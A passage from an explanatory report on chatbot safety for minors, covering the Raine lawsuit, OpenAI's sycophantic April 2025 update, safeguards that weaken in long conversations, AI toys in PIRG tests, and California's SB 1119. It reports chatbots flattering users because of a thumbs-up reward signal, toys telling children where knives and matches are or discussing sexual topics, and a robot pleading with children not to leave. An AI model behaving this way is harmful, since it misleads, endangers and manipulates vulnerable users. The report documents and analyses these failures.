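OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025, calling Adam's death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it (Carrier Management, 2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it and that people around him had ignored his recent cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected to OpenAI's argument that Adam had violated its terms of use.

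Both sides could be describing the same transcripts accurately, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give harmful answers in between. The complaint's count of mentions of suicide, 1,275 by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam, is also inconclusive, because some of ChatGPT's mentions may have been referrals to a suicide hotline. The two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT made things worse, but not really about whether Adam was vulnerable before he started using it, since the complaint quotes him saying that his suicidal thoughts began at about 11.

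The full transcripts would help settle some of this. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint had quoted them selectively and that the company had given them to the court under seal. In December, it added that the family wanted only part of them kept sealed and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision.

No court has ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death. In early 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with about a dozen others so that a single judge could manage similar suits from different counties. He paused the cases until the court assigned one, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that lawyers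 expected at least 50. The litigation could last years. One of the newer suits, announced by Tech Justice Law (2026), concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

### An update that users liked too much

The complaint alleges that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, was sycophantic, and quotes OpenAI's admission that it had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". But that admission was about an update OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam died, so the update can't have affected him. OpenAI's account is more useful as an unusually frank explanation of how a company can accidentally make a chatbot sycophantic.

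OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and that the weight of each signal affects what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. It believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

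A simplified version with two signals shows how this can happen. Let w be the weight of the main signal:

total reward = w × main score + (1 − w) × thumbs score

Suppose a teenager complains that a friend has been distant, and the model could give one of two replies. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so the numbers here are invented.

| Invented reply | Main score | Thumbs score | Total at w = 0.9 | Total at w = 0.6 |
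|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She may be having a hard time. Could you ask her?" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "You're right, she never cared about you." | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

With the same scores, the better reply wins when the main signal has more than 75% of the weight, and the flattering one wins below that. A thumbs-up records how a reply felt when the user read it, and someone who is angry with a friend will often enjoy being told they are right. If the friendship ends a month later, the thumbs-up doesn't reflect that. Meta's engineers also found that thumbs-up data rewarded flattery.

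OpenAI says the update not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company noticed the problem within two days of completing the release, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's tests had missed the problem because none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. That trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so it partly used the same signal that had caused the sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even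 when the metrics look good.

### Why long conversations are harder

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged a weakness that bears directly on their case. In *Helping people when they need it most*, it wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its rules.

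OpenAI doesn't explain why ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. One plausible explanation is that the model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After several hundred intimate messages, that history may influence the next reply more than training that used mostly short examples. A small lapse also stays in the history and can make a larger one more likely.

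Long use would be risky even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose they handle 99.9% of dangerous messages correctly and each failure is independent. The chance of at least one failure over n messages is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If safeguards worked 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 377 messages, the number allegedly flagged in Adam's case, would be about 31%. If they worked 99% of the time, it would be about 98%. Safeguards with either success rate would score highly on a test that sends one dangerous message and checks the reply.

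Independent testers have found a similar pattern. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. The chatbots generally responded better to explicit mentions of suicide in short exchanges than to warning signs that emerged gradually in longer ones. An earlier RAND study, covered by Fortune (2025), also found that answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude needed "further refinement".

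OpenAI has since replaced its models that these findings describe. By May 2026, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5.5 Instant, and GPT-6 followed in October. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a change aimed at this weakness. A separate model now writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious danger, which ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation. The notes are meant to make ChatGPT more careful, whereas the Raines allege that its memory made it more appealing to Adam.

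In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. The company didn't publish the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative gain, safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and far more teenagers would still get unsafe answers in the first case.

### Parental controls and alerts

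In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that take effect when a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The parent can then switch off features such as memory and chat history, or set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. The controls don't apply to teenagers whose parents never link an account, and a teenager can avoid them by opening a second account. The Raines say they learned what ChatGPT had told Adam only by searching his devices after he died. Parents who think their child is using a homework tool may see no reason to set up controls.

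Parents with linked accounts can also receive an alert when OpenAI's system detects that their teenager is in acute distress. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. It later made an exception for minors. In Stocktwits' *OpenAI To Roll Out ChatGPT For Under-18 Users With Parental Control*, Altman says the company will try to reach the parents of a suicidal teenager and, if it can't, will contact the authorities "in case of imminent harm".

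An alert can fail because the software doesn't recognise the danger, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. An alert can also arrive too late, or reach a parent who is part of the problem. Some teenagers who know that ChatGPT may tell their parents will stop mentioning suicide to it, and might then talk to a person or to nobody. Alerts are still the only safeguard in this list that can bring in another person without the teenager having to ask.

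### Guessing who is under 18

Other protections depend on knowing which users are minors. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it was building a system to predict whether a user is under 18. The system is now in use, and its prediction overrides the birthdate in the user's profile. People mistakenly placed in the teenage version can verify their age to leave it, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

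Any such system makes two kinds of error. For N users, of whom a share p are teenagers,

teenagers missed = N × p × (1 − s)

adults misclassified = N × (1 − p) × f

where s is the share of teenagers the system catches and f is the share of adults it mistakes for teenagers. Suppose there are a million users, 8% of them teenagers. The rates below are invented but plausible, and compare a lenient setting with a strict one.

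| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Share of teenagers caught | 85% | 95% |
| Share of adults misclassified | 5% | 15% |
| Teenagers missed, out of 80,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| Adults misclassified, out of 920,000 | 46,000 | 138,000 |

The strict setting correctly identifies 8,000 more teenagers but misclassifies 92,000 more adults, or about 11.5 adults for each extra teenager. Under that setting, most people in the teenage version would be adults. The actual numbers would be far larger, because ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

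An adult misclassified as a minor has a reason to correct the mistake by proving their age, whereas a 15-year-old misclassified as an adult has every reason to leave it uncorrected, so the second error lasts longer. This favours a fairly strict setting. Teenagers could also get around the restrictions, however, if an older friend or sibling helps them pass the age check.

The only teenagers age prediction has to find are those who entered a false birthdate, and they may be more careful than others about what they reveal. The error rate could therefore be low on average but high for these teenagers.

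### Rules for teenagers, and ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, has a separate set of rules for users its system classes as under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the updated rules go beyond a ban on romantic or sexual role-play. ChatGPT should also not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The words "Still your friend", which ChatGPT allegedly wrote to Adam after the remark about his brother, would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

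These rules resemble the "transparent" style that Kim and colleagues tested, which adolescents found helpful even though most preferred the warmer one. But writing a rule doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will follow it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update. A less warm manner also wouldn't necessarily stop teenagers from relying on ChatGPT. In Kirk and colleagues' trial of adults, talking about emotional topics increased reliance more than a relationship-seeking manner did.

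On 18 August 2026, OpenAI combined these protections in ChatGPT for Teens. It applies automatically to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. New features include reminders not to upload sensitive images and "Study Hours", during which ChatGPT guides students through problems by default. The company also announced alerts to parents about eating disorders. Its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, now include tests that OpenAI designs and runs itself. These tests cover how the models respond to teenagers on subjects such as self-harm.

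The feature most directly related to engagement is a reminder to take a break, which appears when a teenager has been active for 90 minutes within three hours. A teenager could use ChatGPT for 80 minutes after school, 80 in the evening and an hour after midnight without seeing it. That adds up to nearly 3.7 hours, Adam's alleged daily average. Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, would prevent the session after midnight, but only if a parent or the teenager had set them. OpenAI could turn on overnight Quiet Hours by default for 13-year-olds and let parents switch them off.

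### What eight states allege

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They filed separately, but their complaints share lawyers and long passages of text (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They point to the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that the company claimed for its app, and to guardrails that users can easily get around. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. Because these claims concern OpenAI's statements and handling of data, the states, unlike the Raines, may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused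 a particular death.

The states argue that sycophancy and imitated emotion show that OpenAI tries to manipulate users, keep them talking and make them dependent. OpenAI says it doesn't aim to hold people's attention or measure success by time spent. Its account of the April 2025 update partly supports both positions. The new training signal rewarded approval rather than time, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days even though users had liked it. But OpenAI had consulted usage patterns, among other measures, before launch. This account is weaker evidence of design for engagement than Chai's paper, which describes training a model to predict whether users would keep talking. Internal documents could strengthen or undermine the states' case.

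When Florida made similar claims in June, OpenAI replied that it had "put in place industry-leading protections and policies", according to ABC11. OpenAI introduced most of those protections after Adam's death, so they are a stronger response to the states' demands for change than to their claims about what happened before.

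## Talking toys for young children

ChatGPT for Teens has a minimum age of 13, and OpenAI says nobody younger may use its models. But toy makers have built those models into plush animals and other toys, and market some of them for children as young as three. Most of the evidence about these toys comes from adults who tested them, because few researchers have watched children play with them.

### Inside the toy

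*Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the annual toy safety report of the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund (Murray, Cross et al., 2025), compares today's talking toys with Mattel's Hello Barbie of 2015. When a child spoke to that doll, Mattel's servers matched the recording against thousands of scripted lines and the doll played the best one. It could also bring up something the child had told it weeks earlier. Mattel withdrew the doll after complaints about hacking and privacy. The newer toys use a language model instead of a script, so nobody has read their replies in advance.

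Suppose a four-year-old tells a toy bear, "My hamster died." A microphone records the words and speech recognition software turns them into text, often on a remote server. The toy's software adds this text to a character prompt, which might describe a cheerful bear talking to a small child, and sends both to a language model run by a company such as OpenAI. Filters may check the child's words, the model's reply or both. A speech program then reads the reply aloud in the bear's voice.

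A mistake at any step affects the later ones. The robot Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", a shooting game for people aged 17 and over, and started talking about the game, even with the user's age set to five.

A plain transcript doesn't capture a wobble in a child's voice, so the model usually receives only the words. Miko 3 also has a camera and facial recognition, and its maker's privacy policy mentions collecting information about a child's "emotional states", but this doesn't show that the robot uses that information to choose its replies. The robot's own display of emotion is much easier to observe, since the face on its screen changes expression and its body moves to match.

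The three toys that Murray and colleagues managed to test differ in how much data leaves the home.

| Toy | When it records | What the maker keeps | Who else may get data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, a plush rocket from Curio | Whenever it is on | Transcripts for 90 days; the company says it deletes the audio promptly | Four named companies, including OpenAI and Perplexity |
| Miko 3, a small robot | After its wake word, until 10 seconds after the child stops talking | Biometric data for up to three years | Unnamed partners, including advertising partners |
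| Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy | While the child presses its paw | No stated policy | Presumably the company whose model it uses |

### Short chats and long ones

Murray and colleagues bought four toys but tested only three, because the fourth could not stay connected to the internet. Curio sells Grok (unrelated to the chatbot of that name) for ages 3 to 12, and Miko 3 is for ages 5 to 10. FoloToy gave no age range for Kumma. The researchers asked each toy about dangerous objects, drugs, sex and violence, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

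In brief exchanges, the toys mostly avoided mature topics. Grok tended to change the subject, and Miko 3 suggested asking a grown-up. The toys were less reliable about household dangers. With the age set to five, Miko 3 told researchers where to find matches and plastic bags, and Kumma also told them where to find knives and pills.

The toys differed more clearly in longer conversations. Kumma ran on GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. After a researcher introduced one sexual term, it gave explicit explanations, brought up further sexual ideas and asked what the user might enjoy. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and this also seems to have happened with Kumma. Grok stayed within its limits. Miko 3 forgot most of what it had heard within a few exchanges, so a long conversation was unlikely to weaken its filters.

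Like the testers who posed as teenagers on Character.AI, these researchers were trying to make the toys fail, and they accept that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. But even a child with a small vocabulary could ask where the matches are.

The toys ranked differently on how readily they let a researcher stop playing. Kumma, which had the weakest filters, answered, "That's ok. Remember, I'm here whenever you want to talk." Grok sometimes suggested doing something fun together. Miko 3 was the most reluctant. When a researcher asked, "Can I go now?", it showed a scared face and proposed another activity. When told the researcher was leaving, it replied, "No, I'll stay with you as long as you want me to." When a researcher wanted to play with friends, it started a nursery rhyme video. It's unclear whether its maker intended this or the software misinterpreted the request.

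Some of these replies resemble the farewell tactics in the Harvard audit of companion apps. In that research, pleading was less effective with adults than appealing to their curiosity. A frightened face might have more effect on a five-year-old, but nobody appears to have tested this. Miko 3 also offered a daily bonus of "gems" for using it, and some of the activities it suggested required a paid subscription.

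### What the companies changed

OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling all its AI toys. It changed its Kumma bear after an internal safety audit, according to The National (2025). The bear was back on sale by December 2025. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that PIRG retested it and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual practices.

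PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report, which Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) summarises. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, so the original fault was evidently fixable. Alilo's plastic bunny, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the first failure. A plush panda from GoLabs listed ten kinds of places to look for knives. The bunny's and panda's filters became less reliable as conversations continued.

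Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that Miko 3 protested less at goodbyes than in earlier tests and that parents could switch off its chatbot entirely. Its maker, Miko, told Giella that PIRG had credited the toy with the most consistent safeguards, and that it outperformed leading general-purpose models on the company's own safety tests. Common Sense Media was harsher in its January *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu, and rates the risk of AI toys as "Unacceptable". Carley (2026), in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*, reports that more than a quarter of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children. The two assessments of Miko 3 don't necessarily conflict, because a toy can have better filters than its competitors and still be a poor companion for a young child.

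The companies that supply the models also have some responsibility. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that developers must keep minors safe and that it gives them tools to detect harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy makers have to use those tools. In March 2026, PIRG reported that it had found more than 20 toys that ran on ChatGPT. Its researchers also built simulated teddy bear chatbots on three major AI platforms in under 15 minutes, with little vetting, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. If developers can get access that easily, suspending one toy maker after a bad report will do little to prevent similar cases.

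### Watching children play

The best-known observational study is a year-long University of Cambridge project, described in the university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. It included structured observations of children aged three to five meeting a generative AI toy for the first time. The toy was Gabbo, a plush character from Curio with an OpenAI chatbot inside. UNB's *Researchers warn AI toys for toddlers may misread emotions, call for regulation* reports that Gabbo did not detect interruptions and could not tell a child's voice from an adult's.

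When a three-year-old told the talking toy Gabbo "I'm sad", it replied "Don't worry!" and began describing itself as happy. It hardly acknowledged the child's sadness. A character prompt telling the toy to be relentlessly cheerful could cause this, but that is a guess. The families of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine complained of almost the opposite fault, that chatbots responded to distress with too much intimacy.

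Affection is harder to design for. One five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", according to Dezeen (2026), and UNB describes the toy's responses to affection as awkward. A warmer answer might not have been better, because a toy that says "I love you" back encourages the child to believe it has feelings. But a cold answer could hurt the child.

The child's remark doesn't show what the child believed, because children also say "I love you" to ordinary teddy bears. Murray and colleagues argue that talking toys still differ in an important way, because a child has to imagine an ordinary bear's affection, whereas a talking toy supplies words of affection that the child did not invent. Researchers could investigate this by asking children whether the talking toy would be sad if left in a cupboard, then asking the same about a silent one.

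Dezeen also reports that Gabbo repeatedly disrupted pretend play and social play. Pretend play requires a partner to accept that a box is a spaceship, and social play at this age often involves several people talking at once, which is hard for a toy that can't tell voices apart. Children also don't necessarily become attached to such toys. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes how University of Washington researchers watched eight children who were curious at first but also showed frustration and antipathy. Eight children are too few to establish a typical reaction, and a first meeting is weak evidence of how children would feel about a toy they had slept with for a year.

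Evidence of benefit is thin as well. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which talking with a chatbot improved primary school pupils' results in English as a foreign language. This is encouraging for language practice, but those pupils were older than Gabbo's users and used the chatbot as part of their lessons. A child-development expert interviewed in *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (Rosalsky, 2026) sees real promise in the technology but also a risk that it will crowd out human relationships. According to AcademicJobs, the Cambridge team found only seven peer-reviewed studies worldwide of generative AI toys for under-fives. A useful trial would give some families a talking bear and others the same bear without the chatbot, then compare the children's vocabulary and their time with other people several months later.

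### Safeguards a three-year-old can't use

Many protections for teenagers assume that the user can read, understand a warning and act on it. A three-year-old can't read a disclaimer, may not understand what "I am an AI" means, and can't use a crisis line or a report button. A reminder to take a break is easy to ignore when the toy is still talking.

Advice to ask an adult can fail to protect a young child when the same answer says where to find something dangerous. When asked about knives, Kumma mentioned a kitchen drawer and a knife block, then recommended asking an adult. A teenager might weigh the warning against the information, but a small child may remember only where to look. Telling the child only to ask a grown-up, as Miko 3 often did, is safer because the answer contains nothing else to act on.

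The maker of a toy for three-year-olds doesn't have to guess whether the user is a minor, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, so it can apply the strictest settings from the start. It can also give parents more access to conversations, since a four-year-old has less need for privacy than a 15-year-old. Curio showed parents full transcripts, while FoloToy showed them nothing. None of the three toys automatically alerted a parent when a worrying subject came up.

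Parents also need accurate usage reports and controls that work. Miko's app showed 19 minutes of use in a week when Murray and colleagues had used the robot for over an hour. They then paid for a subscription and set a daily limit of 30 minutes, but the robot kept running past the limit because it applied only to the children's section of the phone app.

### Moratoria, testing and memory

California's proposed moratorium became law in September 2026. It bans making or selling toys that contain a companion chatbot, according to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026). New York passed a similar law, and Giella reports a proposal in Pennsylvania.

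| State | Length | Toys covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Four years | For children under 16 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| New York | Five years | For children 12 and younger | Signed; takes effect 22 February 2027 |
| Pennsylvania | Three years | AI chatbot toys | Proposed in the state House |

Most of the recorded opposition in California came from groups other than toy makers. The California Legislature's analysis lists the state retailers' association and a civil justice group as opponents. Reason Foundation testified in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that the bill was too broad and would deny children useful technology and discourage investment. Miko told Giella that it supports clear standards and is working to comply with state laws.

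Young children would probably lose little from a temporary ban, since there is little evidence that talking toys benefit them. The objection that the ban is too broad is stronger for a 14-year-old, who might learn a language from a talking robot and can already use ChatGPT. The ban will also settle very little unless researchers run trials while it is in place.

Sellers may look for ways around the bans. More than 155 child safety groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay in November. Daily Voice reports that many of the Amazon listings they found promoted toys for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. A maker might also remove a toy's memory and argue that the toy no longer meets California's definition, which requires the ability to sustain a relationship. It is unclear whether a court would agree.

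Limiting a toy's memory could be a useful safeguard. Miko 3's forgetfulness left fewer ways for inappropriate subjects to come up, but Murray and colleagues thought it might also make the toy less engaging, which gives makers a commercial reason to resist such limits. Limiting memory might do less to prevent attachment, since adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial saw a chatbot with memory as only slightly more like a friend. California's law bans these toys outright rather than limiting their memory.

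Testing standards for AI toys are still mostly proposals. American law already requires independent testing of toys for hazards such as lead and small parts. The Cambridge researchers want a safety kitemark (a British mark showing that a product meets a standard) for AI toys too, and the groups that wrote to Amazon want the toys off sale until independent tests show they are safe. A toy's conversation is harder to certify than its materials, because the same question can get different answers and the maker can replace the model overnight without changing the toy itself. A meaningful test would need to include hour-long conversations and attempts to end them, and the maker would have to repeat it after every model change.

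Amazon has acted before any such standard exists. It began removing AI toys from its site around the start of December, including products from Miko, Curio, Alilo and GoLabs, and now requires brands to get approval before selling them. Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay told Giella that it was unclear how this approval would work, and that eBay had not done the same. Amazon also said it would not sell the toys in California once the ban takes effect, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

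Taking toys off sale doesn't protect children who already have one. The groups' letter asked both retailers to warn those families and offer refunds. The model usually runs on a remote server, so the maker or its supplier could also change the replies of a toy a child already has, or switch off its chatbot.

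## California's law on age checks, default settings and audits

California has imposed a four-year ban on companion-chatbot toys, but it chose to regulate the chatbots that children use on phones and computers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. It was one of 13 laws on children and technology he signed that day, according to LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026).

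A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill because he thought it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a June draft, also describes a ballot measure that Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed. They halted it after child safety groups and others objected, but SB 1119 builds on its framework.

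### What SB 1119 replaces

California already had a chatbot law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025), which took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is AI if they could reasonably mistake it for a person. Companies must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. These duties cover users of any age and remain in force.

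SB 243 added three duties towards users a company knows are minors. The company must tell them they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Because these duties depend on the company knowing a user's age, it has little reason to find out which users are minors.

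SB 1119 deletes all three and replaces them with a much longer list. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), gives no later date for the deletion, so it should take effect with the rest of the law in January 2027. Most of the replacements don't start until that July, so for six months companies may have fewer specific duties towards minors than they do now. This looks like an oversight.

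| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The law takes effect, including the duty to determine age |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, safety policies, crisis protocols, default settings, parental controls and limits on advertising and data use begin |
| 1 January 2028 | Companies must have tested whether children and parents can find and use the safety features |
| 1 January 2029 | Large companies must have had their existing chatbots audited |
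| 1 January 2032 | The audit exemption for smaller companies ends |

### Why a homework chatbot can be a companion

A hypothetical company with $40 million in annual revenue sells a homework chatbot. The chatbot remembers earlier conversations, so it can return to the fractions a student got wrong last week.

SB 1119 keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on whether a system can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, not on how it is marketed. A homework chatbot probably qualifies if it can console a student about a fight with a friend and bring it up again the next day.

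The company might point to an exclusion for bots used only for purposes such as customer service, technical assistance, or "productivity and analysis related to source information". But any homework helper that also discusses friends would have trouble qualifying, because of the word "only". The committee's staff say that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots. There is a good case for a definition this broad, given that Adam Raine started out asking ChatGPT about geometry. The broad definition also explains some of the lobbying. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get state rules written to exempt some key products.

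The law exempts colleges that provide a chatbot solely for educational use and employers that provide one solely to their staff. It has no such exemption for secondary schools, where most of the homework chatbot's users would be.

### Determine age or protect everyone

The company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. An app determines age mostly by requesting a signal from the operating system. Under a separate California law, the operating system collects an age when someone sets up an account, then sends apps one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. A company that receives the signal is legally considered to know the user's age range.

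If a web browser does not supply this signal, the company must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, which requires it to have reasonably determined that a user is not a minor. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the state attorney general's draft rules would accept an age estimate from a face scan, government identification, or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor and reveal nothing else. The draft rules would not accept a birthdate that the user types in. Another bill, AB 1856, proposed extending the signal to websites.

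The device's age signal is only as accurate as the age entered during setup, so a 15-year-old who gave a false birthdate, or a child who borrows a parent's tablet, could pass as an adult in the app but not on the website. There is good evidence that asking for a birthdate doesn't keep children out of chatbots, but none yet that a device signal works better, because the system only starts in 2027.

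More accurate age checks require users to give up more privacy. An identity document is hard to fake, but it lets a company or its contractor identify exactly who is confiding in the chatbot, and some adults don't have one. A face scan needs no document but often can't distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. OpenAI's age prediction also misclassifies some minors as adults and some adults as minors.

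A company that applies the child protections to every user avoids collecting any of this information, but adults who don't prove their age then get a child's default settings. A company can also exclude minors. It then has to determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it is exempt from almost all the other requirements. That could be the cheapest choice for a small homework company, and it would create, on a small scale, the ban that Newsom said he wanted to avoid.

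Colorado's 2026 chatbot law is broader in one respect, because it requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, whether or not the service can act as a companion. Eichen and Leong, the only source here on Colorado's rule, expect largely the same methods to satisfy both states' laws.

### Risk assessment before release

If the homework company keeps its teenage users, it must assess four kinds of harm to minors before releasing a new chatbot or substantially changing an old one. These are physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The company must describe how it tested for them and, if it relied only on public benchmarks, explain why. It must then take and record reasonable measures against the risks it found. It must also publish a child safety policy that describes its protections in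 general terms.

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 supports testing before release, although the company's required tests missed the problem. The choice of tests matters, because standard benchmarks also failed to detect harm to the few susceptible users in simulations by Williams and colleagues. The law's request for a justification mildly encourages better tests, though a company could meet it with a paragraph. No comparable evidence shows that publishing a safety policy protects anyone, but prosecutors and journalists can check whether a company keeps a published promise.

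The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) led a group of trade associations that opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, but called it an important step in the right direction. According to the committee's summary, the groups found "severe" psychological harm to "a reasonable child" nearly impossible to interpret because children differ so much in development and resilience. The final text keeps that wording. The objection has some force, since a remark about weight might deeply affect one 13-year-old but not another. It is less persuasive as a reason to leave psychological harm out of the law, because most of the lawsuits over chatbots and minors allege it.

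### When a student mentions suicide

The company's crisis protocol must refer students to a service such as a suicide hotline. If the company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or both. It must not notify the parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child when it notifies a parent.

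If the company learns that a student has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

Referrals are sensible, but Adam's case suggests they may not be enough, since OpenAI says he received more than 100. No trial appears to have tested whether alerts from a chatbot to parents prevent self-harm, so this part of the law is based on clinical common sense. The requirement to reduce any material risk that the chatbot will itself promote suicide is more demanding, because a company can test for that directly, including in long conversations.

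### Memory, notifications and time limits

By default, the homework chatbot must not use a student's old conversations in new ones or send push notifications, and it must limit each student to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, so they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. This closes a gap in OpenAI's original parental controls. Parents can also block all access for a child under 16, and the company must promote the controls to them.

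The rule on memory is looser for students aged 16 and 17. They can reopen a stored conversation if the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. The company can also turn memory on by default if it has effective controls, such as limits on long conversations, to stop memory from weakening its safeguards. That condition addresses the weakening of safeguards in long conversations, which OpenAI has acknowledged.

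The case for switching memory off to prevent attachment is weaker. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory made little difference to how adults felt about the chatbot, though it could matter more to a 14-year-old whose chatbot has stored months of confidences. For now, privacy and the safeguards are better reasons for the rule.

The two-hour limit would have cut Adam's alleged daily average of 3.7 hours by nearly half, if nobody had changed it. No study has tested such a limit on minors. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which a break from AI assistants made adults less lonely, but they stopped completely instead of cutting down. The limit also applies to each company's chatbots separately, so a student could spend two hours on one company's app and two more on another's.

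TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that such limits make little sense for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for school. The homework chatbot's time limit counts chemistry revision the same as a long conversation about loneliness. Kirk and colleagues found more reliance after emotional conversations, so a limit on only those conversations might be better targeted, but the company would have to monitor what students were talking about.

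Break reminders and the ban on default notifications could plausibly reduce use, but there is no direct evidence that they do. Rauh and colleagues found that companion apps use messages to bring people back, but that doesn't show how much less teenagers would use an app without them. A one-hour cap on sessions would have made SB 243's three-hour reminder redundant. SB 1119 requires "usage reminders" without specifying how often. It also requires periodic notices that the chatbot is AI, although a label of this kind did not reduce persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

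The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent certain kinds of reply, such as those that discourage a child from taking a break. Its ban on dark patterns covers only the design of the safety features and controls. Under that ban, a company can't make the parental controls hard to find, but only the rules on replies could cover a chatbot that makes a child feel guilty for saying goodbye.

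### Audits and penalties

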